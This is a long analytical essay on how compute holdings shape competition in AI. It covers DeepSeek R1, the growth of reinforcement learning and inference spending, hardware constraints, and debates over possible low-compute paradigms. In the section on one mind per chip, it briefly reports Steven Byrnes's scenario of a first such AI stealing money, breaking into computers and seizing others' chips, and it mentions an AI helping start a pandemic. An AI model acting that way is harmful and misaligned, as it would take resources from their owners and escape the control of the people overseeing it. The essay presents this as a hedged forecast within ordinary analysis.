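Incumbents could also have copied the method cheaply if a small laboratory had invented it. OpenAI plans to spend about $95,000 a minute on compute in 2026, so R1's $294,000 would be about three minutes of that spending. Incumbents also had base models at least as good as V3. When a new training stage is cheap and builds on existing models, a laboratory of any size that invents it has little protection from copying.

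DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's o1 on mathematics despite having less compute. OpenAI's larger holdings may have helped it improve its models further afterwards. GPT-5, released in August 2025, still scored higher on Epoch AI's index than DeepSeek's December 2025 model. This fits the claim that more compute gives a lead once a method is expensive to scale, but does not prove it, because OpenAI also had more revenue and staff.

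R1 is weak evidence about what would happen if a new method replaced pretraining. Reasoning models made a good base model more valuable, so companies that already had one could move quickly. A method that needed no base model would take away that advantage, but it would also leave entrants without a free model to start from, and they would have to pay for all of their training.

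## How spending moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference

The reinforcement learning that produced R1 cost DeepSeek about 5% as much as training the base model. Other developers soon gave this stage a larger share of their spending, and the resulting models also used more compute per answer. Much chip time is now used to generate text, either for training or for customers. Large compute holdings may be less of an advantage for this work, because its hardware requirements differ from those of pretraining and customers pay for part of it.

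### OpenAI's compute budget

The most detailed figures are for OpenAI, and nearly all are estimates. For 2024, Epoch AI relied on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September, so the last quarter was a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, for a total of $2 billion. On that assumption, 74% of OpenAI's compute spending went to research and development and 26% to inference.

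Little of the research money went to the runs that produced released models. The largest was GPT-4.5's, which Epoch AI estimates used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Denain and Wu estimate that all the final runs together cost about $500 million, or 7% of the compute budget. The remaining $4.5 billion of research money, two-thirds of the budget, went to experiments and other research.

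OpenAI split its 2025 compute budget roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that put OpenAI's cloud spending that year at $16 billion. That implies about $8 billion for each, so inference spending more than quadrupled in a year while research spending grew by about 60%. The inference figure is probably too low because it excludes OpenAI models that Microsoft runs for its own customers, which might add about 25% to OpenAI's total compute.

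Epoch AI gives no split for 2026. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, puts inference at 30% to 50% of a lab's compute but cites no source.

### The growing share of reinforcement learning

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Until late 2024, it usually took about a hundredth as much compute as pretraining, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that reasoning methods then made post-training so much more productive that a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training needs $20 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training.

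This helps explain how GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at tasks such as programming while probably using less training compute. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time to run the extra experiments and prepare the extra training tasks while Anthropic was ahead of it in programming. OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model. Any saving was only in the final training run. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

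Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months, and every further increase would then be expensive. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

The company then called xAI says it reached that point with Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) reports that the company used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", after improvements that made its training six times as efficient. It doesn't give the number of operations. According to R&D World, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed that Grok 4 had ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as any rival model, but outsiders can't check this.

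In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord also read a chart from xAI's launch video as showing equal amounts of compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning. He thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level.

DeepSeek has published more about its training compute than its American rivals have. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and only 5,000 for post-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining budget. If that refers to V3's pretraining budget, post-training took at least 266,000 GPU-hours, over 50 times as many as it did for V3.

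| Model | Post-training compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 0.2% | DeepSeek's own GPU-hours |
| First reasoning models (2024) | About 1% | Ord's estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | About 5% | DeepSeek's own GPU-hours |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About 100% | xAI's own statement and chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | More than 10% | DeepSeek's own statement |

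Pretraining still matters. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3.2 knows less about the world than the leading closed models, and attributes the gap to using less total training compute.

The cost of a single run also understates total spending on post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open 32-billion-parameter model, puts the cost of training at $2.75 million and the length of post-training at about nine days. The developers ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, because there is less theory to guide those choices than in pretraining. Testing intermediate versions also took a larger share of compute, because reasoning models write long answers. Pretraining still used most of the GPU-hours.

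### What each kind of work needs from hardware

Pretraining favours large clusters with very fast internal networks because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data frequently. A developer can give each group of chips a copy of the model and a different part of the training data, but the groups then have to exchange their adjustments after every step to keep the copies the same. A model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 64 gigabytes. If the groups exchange about that much data, each exchange takes 1.3 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits a second, and about eight and a half minutes over an internet connection of one gigabit a second. For larger models, developers also split each copy across several chips, which then have to exchange intermediate results many times within a step.

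Reinforcement learning splits the work between chips that generate answers to problems and chips that use the answers' scores to adjust the model. Only the chips that adjust the model need fast links. A training round like R1-Zero's produces 512 answers, which at 10,000 tokens each and about four bytes per token come to about 20 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the model's size. Chips in another building or country can easily send back that much data. They also need the adjusted model from time to time, but they can keep generating answers with a slightly outdated version while they wait, and the ratio $\rho_i$ in R1-Zero's formula partly corrects for the difference.

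In reinforcement learning, a model writes attempts at tasks, which uses little of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, and they use an even lower range in their appendix. A developer who moves a dollar from pretraining to reinforcement learning may therefore get less than half as many operations for it.

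Reinforcement learning also helps only where the model can make many attempts under identical conditions. The essay on Patel's website uses this to explain why models have been slow to learn how to use ordinary websites. A thousand copies of a model can each work on a copy of the same software project, but a shop such as Amazon would detect and block a thousand copies trying its checkout. Developers have to build imitation websites instead, which takes labour as well as chips.

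The speed of inference, and of generating attempts in reinforcement learning, depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. A model generates one token at a time, and the chip must read all the model's parameters for each one. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so reading 64 gigabytes of parameters takes about 19 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, about 64 billion operations, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond at the chip's top speed. When the chip serves a single user, its arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

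The usual remedy is to generate many answers at once, so that each time the chip reads a parameter, it can use it for all of them. In this example, reading and arithmetic take equally long at about 300 simultaneous answers. Long reasoning makes this harder because the chip must also read a separate record of each conversation, which grows with every token. DeepSeek-V3.2 limits this reading by attending to only part of the earlier text.

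Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within American limits on sales to China. It has roughly a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed and about the same memory speed. That makes it a poor choice for pretraining, but in the example above it would keep up with an H100 until it had to write about 50 answers at once. Export rules that restrict only arithmetic speed therefore hold back pretraining much more than inference. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) suggests that controls should also consider memory speed and the links between chips.

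A specialised inference chip's faster memory helps most when a customer wants one answer very quickly, or when conversations are too long to process many at a time. It helps less when a chip processes many short answers together, because a GPU doing this already uses much of its arithmetic capacity. A GPU owner could therefore lose the urgent and long-conversation work to a better chip but keep the bulk processing of short answers.

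### How much the new spending buys

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord argues that most of the improvement in reasoning models comes from longer answers. To separate the effect of answer length from that of training, he compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an earlier model that he assumed was its base. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far below it the base model fell. That distance is the improvement from training at equal answer length, and the rest came from longer answers.

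| Test | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Gain from longer answers (percentage points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest reasoning was about 30 times as long as the base model's, so it cost about 30 times as much. Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the improvement to each cause. All these figures describe one pair of models from early in the development of reasoning models.

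In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord compares two curves from OpenAI's announcement of o1. Increasing inference compute a hundredfold raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Data that OpenAI published on o3's training fit the same slope. As a rule of thumb, ten times the reinforcement learning compute improves performance about as much as letting the model write three times as much.

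He thinks developers accepted this poor return because the stage started out so small. Let $r$ be the compute for reinforcement learning divided by the compute for pretraining. Total training compute is then proportional to $1+r$, and a tenfold increase in $r$ multiplies it by

$$\frac{1+10r}{1+r}$$

| Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
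| From 1% to 10% | 1.09-fold |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8-fold |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5-fold |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2-fold |

By Ord's rule, all four steps bring a similar improvement. He estimates that an advance as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute, would require a million times as much reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4, that would take five new data centres for every GPU in xAI's cluster and five years of the world's electricity. He concluded that scaling reinforcement learning would soon stop bringing gains for relatively little compute, and that developers would have to rely on inference.

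If his rule held generally, an entrant with a hundredth of its rival's compute for reinforcement learning could make up the difference by letting its model write about ten times as much. DeepSeek describes something similar: V3.2 usually needs longer outputs than Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to reach the same quality, although DeepSeek had less compute at every stage, not only in reinforcement learning. Longer outputs can compensate only up to a point, because the benefit of longer reasoning eventually levels off.

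Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions both the slope and whether the costs will last. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its o1 chart, and Ord read the slope from only a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one scaling study, a newer training recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at much smaller scale. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100. Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI had little reason to make the reinforcement learning stage efficient while it was still cheap, and has probably improved it since.

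The cost of a given result also falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that costs across tasks fall by a factor of five to ten each year. A job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $500 two years later. The estimate may be too high, because small models that learned from larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

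The two sides agree that new abilities are expensive at first. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to compare the cost of models and people doing the same programming work. Per hour of human work, GPT-5 cost about $13 on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and about $120, as much as a human engineer, on two-hour tasks. METR described the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models as estimates, and Ord suspects they were several times too high.

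At Epoch AI's rate, an entrant can save money by waiting. If costs fall five- to tenfold in a year, they fall by a factor of two to three in six months, which is about how long the best open models lag behind the frontier on some tests. The incumbent has those six months to itself but pays two to three times as much for each result.

### Scattered chips

Models can generate attempts at a task with little communication between chips, so people outside the large companies have tried to train models on chips spread across many locations. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one company combines several of its data centres, from decentralised training, in which volunteers or small firms contribute chips over the internet. Both use algorithms in which the copies of a model exchange adjustments much less often, cutting traffic by a factor of up to 500. For the 64-gigabyte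 model above, a 500-fold cut would reduce communication from eight and a half minutes per step to about one second.

Start-ups have used these methods to pretrain models of about 10 billion parameters on chips spread across several continents. The chips training one of them, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. These models did worse on benchmarks than other models of their size. Kryś and colleagues expect post-training to suit scattered chips better, but the early evidence is discouraging. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning on scattered chips, seemed to perform worse than the model it started from. Kryś and colleagues note that the cause may be flaws common to much reinforcement learning research rather than the scattered chips.

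Many privately owned chips could in principle take part. At its peak, the volunteer protein-simulation project Folding@home combined about 280,000 GPUs, but these were mostly consumer chips doing a different kind of calculation. By mid-2025 the best-known start-ups in this field had raised only about $145 million, roughly what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in one day of 2026.

Large companies can use the same algorithms. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, as Google did with Gemini 1.5. This helps an incumbent that cannot get enough electricity at one site, and it lets older or smaller clusters contribute to a frontier model. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the largest cloud companies to stay ahead. Looser links make both an entrant's small clusters and an incumbent's leftover clusters useful, but the incumbent has more of them.

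### Moving an existing fleet to new work

Owners can reassign their chips much faster than they can build data centres. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that developers could keep making training runs five times larger each year for another year or two just by giving training a bigger share of the chips they had. Developers can also move chips from training to other work, though chips bought for pretraining may do that work less well.

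Suppose an incumbent moves 400,000 H100s from pretraining to generating text, and an entrant has 100,000 H100 equivalents of hardware perfectly suited to that work. The table shows the results if the incumbent's chips keep all of their usefulness and if they keep half. It uses a rental price of $2 an hour and Ord's slopes for AIME, which apply only in the middle of the curve.

| | Full efficiency | Half efficiency |
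|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's useful chips | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Incumbent's compute divided by entrant's | 4 | 2 |
| Incumbent's lead if both use the chips for reinforcement learning | 9 points | 4.5 points |
| Incumbent's lead if both use them to answer the same number of questions | 18 points | 9 points |
| Value of the incumbent's useful compute per year | $7.0 billion | $3.5 billion |

At half efficiency the incumbent loses $3.5 billion of computing a year and half of its lead in points, but it remains ahead. The two would be level only at a conversion factor of 0.25. If the incumbent has many more customers, it must divide its chips among more questions, so the entrant's position is somewhat better than the table shows. The incumbent's cost per answer also doubles at half efficiency, so the entrant may be able to undercut its prices even with a weaker model.

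### Whether large holders gain

Inference can favor developers with large compute holdings because every answer uses additional compute. Ord (2025) calculates in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if a new model needs 100 times as much inference per task, its owner can run it on only 1% as many tasks with the same chips. A developer with more chips can serve more people or give each of them better answers. Copying the model's parameters also brings less benefit, since the copier still needs the compute to run them.

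A large holder of compute might also use inference to train better models. Ord describes a loop in which a developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new version to reach the same answers without the long reasoning, and repeats. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, learned Go this way, and after three days of training it beat an earlier champion program 100 games to none. When Ord wrote in October 2025, no laboratory was known to have made the loop work for language models, and he thought it might stall early.

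But Ord also thinks the shift could help smaller companies compete. A developer must pay for pretraining before it has anything to sell, but it can pay for inference out of revenue. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.7 billion, roughly twice its inference bill. Inference also does not require one enormous site, so a company can rent chips from several suppliers as its sales grow. According to Denain and Wu, the Chinese company MiniMax already rents all its research compute and spent $141 million on it in a year, less than 3% of what OpenAI spent.

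Epoch AI estimates that the five largest developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But their demand is growing faster than supply, and by May 2026 the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since January. An entrant that rents chips has to pay the higher price, while a company that owns its chips or rents them under a long contract is partly protected from the increase.

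Anthropic's growth in 2026 supports parts of both views. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, and it used the money to rent more chips. It agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's first large cluster, Colossus 1, which is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Revenue from customers thus allowed a company with a stronger position in AI to take over the use of chips held by one with a weaker position.

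A small developer could not have afforded the deal, since the yearly price is about 100 times MiniMax's research budget. SpaceX still earns a return on the chips because demand for inference kept the old cluster valuable.

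## Proposed methods that would need little compute

Developers with more compute benefited more from reasoning models and longer inference, at least up to a point. Some researchers expect a future method to need so little compute that a small team could train a human-level AI on a few chips. Nobody has built such a system. The support for this view comes from arguments, forecasts and small experiments, which are weaker evidence than measurements of existing models.

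### The brain as an existence proof

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, sets out a detailed version of this view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He believes that language models will never manage some things people can do, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without outside help. He does not defend this belief in the essay and expects events to settle it soon. He reasons that some learning algorithm can do such things, because people can.

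Byrnes infers from human biology that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have not yet found. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, starting from random settings. The instructions for building a brain must also fit in the genome, which is fairly small. The human brain's design has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it has enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets.

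Byrnes guesses that an AI of this kind could match a person's ability and speed on about one consumer gaming GPU, and that one such chip would even be enough to train it from scratch. He puts the training compute at less than a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is $2 \times 10^{22}$. Ten H100s running at 30% of their top speed would take 11 weeks to do that much computation, which would cost about $37,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Elsewhere in the essay, Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks on something like ten H100s, or about $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. These guesses are rough, but both amounts are tiny by the standards of frontier training.

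Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could use the method once it became known. He also expects incumbents to get little warning. He estimates that going from the first impressive results to an AI far better than people at nearly everything would take at most 30 person-years of research and two calendar years. He expects the new paradigm to arrive in 5 to 25 years but admits that nobody knows.

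The brain is a general learner that runs on very little power, but that doesn't prove a GPU can do the same job. Byrnes's hardware estimate also depends on his opinions about which of the brain's activities matter. One reader replied that counting arithmetic operations is misleading, because the brain sends signals along an enormous number of connections and GPUs are much worse at moving data than at multiplying it. He gave a figure of 5,000 GPUs to match one brain, but it came from a chatbot and he had not checked it.

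Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the computation in a human lifetime at roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, 15 times the larger of Byrnes's two amounts. He estimated in 2025 that a training run of that size cost about $200,000. Thousands of companies could afford this, so Byrnes's conclusion about the number of capable groups would largely stand even if Greenblatt's figure were correct.

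The computation in a human lifetime doesn't include evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's design. Greenblatt gives some weight to the possibility that researchers will need far more than a lifetime's worth of compute, though he considers evolution an extremely inefficient way to search. Past inventions such as the transformer took very little compute to discover, which is some evidence for Byrnes's view.

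### Whether an inefficient version would come first

Greenblatt's main objection is that researchers will find a poor version of the new method before a good one. If the first version that works needs 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime, it would take $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP by his estimate. That is about the size of the largest training runs today, so only a few incumbents could use it. He expects someone with a very large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superhuman system on a gaming GPU.

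Byrnes replies that researchers will make the algorithm efficient while it still works only on toy problems, because a researcher with a slow program would rather speed it up than wait a year for the result. Most of this work would be done before the method could do anything that language models can't. This is possible, but developers have usually turned to efficiency after a method proved useful. Epoch AI suspects this happened with reinforcement learning at OpenAI.

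The two also disagree about how hard it is for an AI to pass through the range of human ability. Byrnes compares his hypothetical AI to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that taught itself board games. He says that reaching the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took very little more. Greenblatt estimates from AlphaGo Zero's training record that the same step takes 30 to 300 times the compute needed to reach a skilled level. If Greenblatt is right, an entrant with few chips could train a skilled program, while an incumbent with 300 times as many could use the same algorithm to train a strongly superhuman one.

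Other commenters doubted that the brain has a single secret. Evolution keeps small changes that are useful, so the brain is probably a collection of many improvements, each of which helped by itself. Researchers who found them one at a time would build gradually better systems, giving incumbents time to notice. Someone else replied that engineers developed steam engines in small steps from cruder machines, but a person who copies a modern engine part by part may find that it doesn't run until the last part is in place.

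Another objection, from one commenter, is that alternatives to the transformer such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, which process text in other ways, match it but do not substantially beat it. The commenter infers that these designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Their record is decent evidence that another network design, trained on the same text in the same way, would not reduce compute by a factor of 1,000. It is much weaker evidence against Byrnes's proposal, which would change how the system learns. One reply to the comment was that the shared bottleneck could be the general approach that all these designs have in common.

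Byrnes concedes that late, sudden breakthroughs are rare in fields where people could make a fortune from them, though he offers wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin as exceptions. Greenblatt puts about a 3% probability on a team with less than 32 H100s' worth of compute taking a system from unimpressive to vastly superhuman in under two weeks, before a larger group builds powerful AI. This event is narrower than the one Byrnes describes, which could take up to two years. Greenblatt also gives a 10% probability that a developer of any size makes a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research. Greenblatt calls his views unstable, and forecasts of this kind have no track record.

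### If one mind needs one chip

If Byrnes is right about the hardware and one chip can run one human-level AI, a developer with a million chips could run a million of them. Alexander's argument that large laboratories can quickly supply a new paradigm with compute would apply too, and the laboratories would not have to complete a large training run first. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of such AIs, but he uses the number to argue that the AIs could survive without people and doesn't discuss who would own them.

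How much the extra copies help depends on the work. Take an incumbent with 1.74 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, and an entrant with 32. If $N$ copies produce output in proportion to $N^{\beta}$, the incumbent's advantage is

$$\left(\frac{1{,}740{,}000}{32}\right)^{\beta}$$

The values of $\beta$ in the table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Type of work | $\beta$ | Incumbent's output divided by entrant's |
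|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs, such as answering customers | 1 | 54,000 |
| Research that copies can partly share out | 0.5 | 230 |
| A problem that hardly divides | 0.2 | 9 |
| A chain of steps that one mind must take in order | 0 | 1 |

An incumbent could also use its chips to make each AI better. According to Byrnes, an AI could go beyond the human level by having more neurons, running faster or merging what different copies have learned. Greenblatt's rough understanding is that a human brain ten times as large, once adapted to its size, would gain about four standard deviations of IQ. If that applied to AI, ten chips might be more useful running one large AI than running ten separate ones, and the last row of the table would understate the incumbent's advantage.

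A method that needs very little compute would not necessarily make large holdings worthless. When an AI needs fewer chips, each chip does more valuable work. An entrant whose AI did $20 of work an hour on a chip rented for $2 an hour could use the surplus to rent nine more chips, and everyone else using the method would have the same reason to rent more. Rental prices would rise until much of the gain went to the owners of chips, which are often cloud companies.

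The reply holds only once incumbents know the method. An entrant whose method needs no data centre can use it fully from the first day, and stays ahead until someone copies it. If copying takes four months, as it did with o1-preview, the entrant could rent a few thousand GPUs in the meantime. A few thousand human-level AIs could do a lot in those months, but that would probably not make up for the incumbents having a fleet hundreds of times larger once they caught up.

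Byrnes expects a more drastic outcome, in which the first system quickly becomes far more capable than any person and can earn or steal money, break into computers and take over chips that belong to others. The incumbents' data centres would still be valuable, but their owners might no longer control them. For this to happen, the system would have to improve extremely fast and defences would have to fail almost everywhere, so this outcome is much less certain than the low-compute method itself.

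For governments, the number of copies may matter less than whether a hostile group has any. A million AIs in one company's data centres do not offset the harm from a single one that helps somebody start a pandemic. Byrnes therefore thinks knowing the location of every giant data centre would help governments only slightly. Under his assumptions, export controls could limit how many AIs a country runs but could not stop it from training one, because ten H100s are too few to track.

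### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

Some very small networks have outperformed large language models on narrow tests. The best-known examples come from ARC-AGI, a family of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang et al., 2025) reported that a network with 27 million parameters solved about 40% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, then tried the model on puzzles it had kept private. The model solved 32% of those from ARC-AGI-1 and 2% of those from the harder ARC-AGI-2. The foundation also replaced the model's two-level design with an ordinary transformer of the same size and got nearly the same results. Most of the benefit came from letting the network revise its answer repeatedly.

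Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified the idea in *Less is More*. Her Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, about 0.001% as many as DeepSeek-R1, and trains in two or three days on four H100s, which costs $400 to $600 at $2 per GPU-hour. She reported scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, while the foundation measured 40% and 6%. These scores beat several well-known reasoning models of the time, including R1.

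The tiny networks' lead over large models did not last. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 90% on ARC-AGI-1 and 54% on ARC-AGI-2, and later models have done better. The tiny networks also train on the example grids of the puzzles they have to solve, and they cannot perform any other task. Their results show that repeated revision can replace many parameters on a well-defined task. Incumbents can use the same method, and nobody has shown that it can reduce the size of a general system by a similar amount.

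### What the new laboratories are betting on

Several prominent researchers have started companies to look for alternatives to today's language models. Only some of them promise to use less compute.

Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the lab as an attempt to reduce compute demands through learning in real time. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". Oak Lab aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

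In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Javed admits that this is impossible with current technology, because just storing a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts, but he hopes it will be possible in five to ten years. Sutton notes that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 by then. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters fill the memory of 25 H100s, which together draw up to 17,500 watts. The project therefore needs better hardware or a more compact way to store the model, as well as a better algorithm.

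If Oak Lab succeeded, a large supply of electricity would still be valuable, because one gigawatt could run 50 million agents at 20 watts each, not counting cooling. But the agents might need a new kind of memory, in which case an incumbent's buildings and grid connections would keep more of their value than its chips.

Javed also expects a new kind of algorithm to perform worse than existing ones for a while before it catches up, and he thinks the big laboratories are too tied to their products to accept that. Oak Lab plans to start with a handful of people and grow slowly.

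According to Fortune (2026), Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, and Sudip Roy raised $50 million for Adaption Labs, which is trying to build models that adapt to individual tasks and need less computing power than the leading ones. At $2 per GPU-hour, the whole sum would rent about 2,900 GPUs for a year. OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026 comes to the same amount every nine hours.

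The other three companies want a different method, but not necessarily one that needs less compute. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs to develop world models, which learn to predict the consequences of actions. His design, called JEPA, compresses its input into a more abstract summary and then predicts that summary instead of every pixel or word. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that a robot using one version could move objects it had never seen before. Discarding detail might save compute, but Google DeepMind has announced plans for "massive" world models, so incumbents are already working on the idea with large fleets of chips.

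David Silver, who led reinforcement learning work at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in November 2025 (Hemmadi, 2026, *Star DeepMind researcher with Alberta roots launches new startup*). His best-known earlier project became AlphaGo. Programs of that type can learn without human examples, but they need enormous numbers of practice games instead, so if this approach succeeds, it could easily increase demand for chips.

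Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, says the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". He thinks scaling up current methods is no longer enough, but evidently does not expect good ideas to remove the need for large computers.

None of these statements includes a number of chips, so they cannot show how little compute the companies need. The founders also have a financial interest in what they say, because a company that cannot match OpenAI's spending has to tell investors that spending is not decisive. Sutton and Javed gave their interview to a venture capital firm, and Sutton mentioned that he had talked with the firm that day about investing. The founders do have unusual expertise, and some gave up senior positions to make these bets, which suggests that they believe in them. The bets could still fail, and Transformer finds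 little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

### Learning on the job

Many of these researchers want AI that keeps learning while people use it. The parameters of today's language models stay fixed after release, so an assistant that seems to remember a user is reading notes from a separate database. If a developer simply trained the model further on each conversation, the changes would overwrite older knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the brain avoids this partly by storing new memories in the hippocampus, a separate region that learns quickly, while the cortex changes slowly.

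Developers can work around the problem by mixing old training material with the new, giving the model a longer text to read, or adding a small set of trainable parameters to a frozen model. Google's experimental Titans design has a small memory module that updates itself when the model encounters something surprising. Sutton proposes a more thorough fix, in which each parameter would have its own learning speed, so that most of them barely change when a new example arrives, and the network would keep adding units with random settings to preserve its ability to learn. Javed says developers could not add this to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. That would make an incumbent's trained models less valuable and its ability to pay for another large training run more valuable.

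Some researchers doubt that continual learning requires a new paradigm. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from continual learning. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that developers would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026, but that August Patel still wrote about it as a future development.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that such learning would change which resource is scarce. He writes that the most valuable information appears only when people use a model: what their organisations do, what they want, and where the model goes wrong. Developers cannot buy this information from the internet or recreate most of it in a data centre. For example, it may take months to learn whether a business plan worked.

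The company that makes the programming tool Cursor already trains on such data. Its autocomplete model handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. But it needs that many requests because it learns slowly, and it learns the same task from every user. Learning one office's habits from a few weeks of work would require a method that learns much more from each example. Patel describes one candidate, in which the developer trains the original model to match the predictions the same model makes after a long working session. The parameters would then store what the model learned during the session.

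If this worked, a lead in users could keep growing. Patel reasons in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) that the best model would attract the most demanding work, learn the most from it and get better still. Customers would also find it hard to leave, because switching would be like replacing an experienced employee with a new one. He adds that developers would lose ground by holding back their best models. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it, and a rival with a slightly worse product could have spent those months learning from customers.

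The advantage would then go to companies with many users, which may not be the ones with the most chips. A small company that dominated one profession might learn things about it that OpenAI could not. But the returns would probably diminish, because the first thousand copies working as consultants will come across more new situations than the next thousand. Users can also refuse to share their data, and Patel acknowledges that merging what separate copies have learned may be harder than updating each one.

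Users and chips are not independent either, since a company needs chips to serve its users. Personal models would make serving them more expensive. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 uses its chips efficiently only if it writes more than 2,400 answers at once. If every customer had a fully separate set of parameters, a large corporate customer might generate enough traffic to reach that number, but serving a single person could take more than 100 times as much compute per answer. Small sets of parameters added to a shared model would avoid much of this extra compute, if they could hold enough of what the model had learned.

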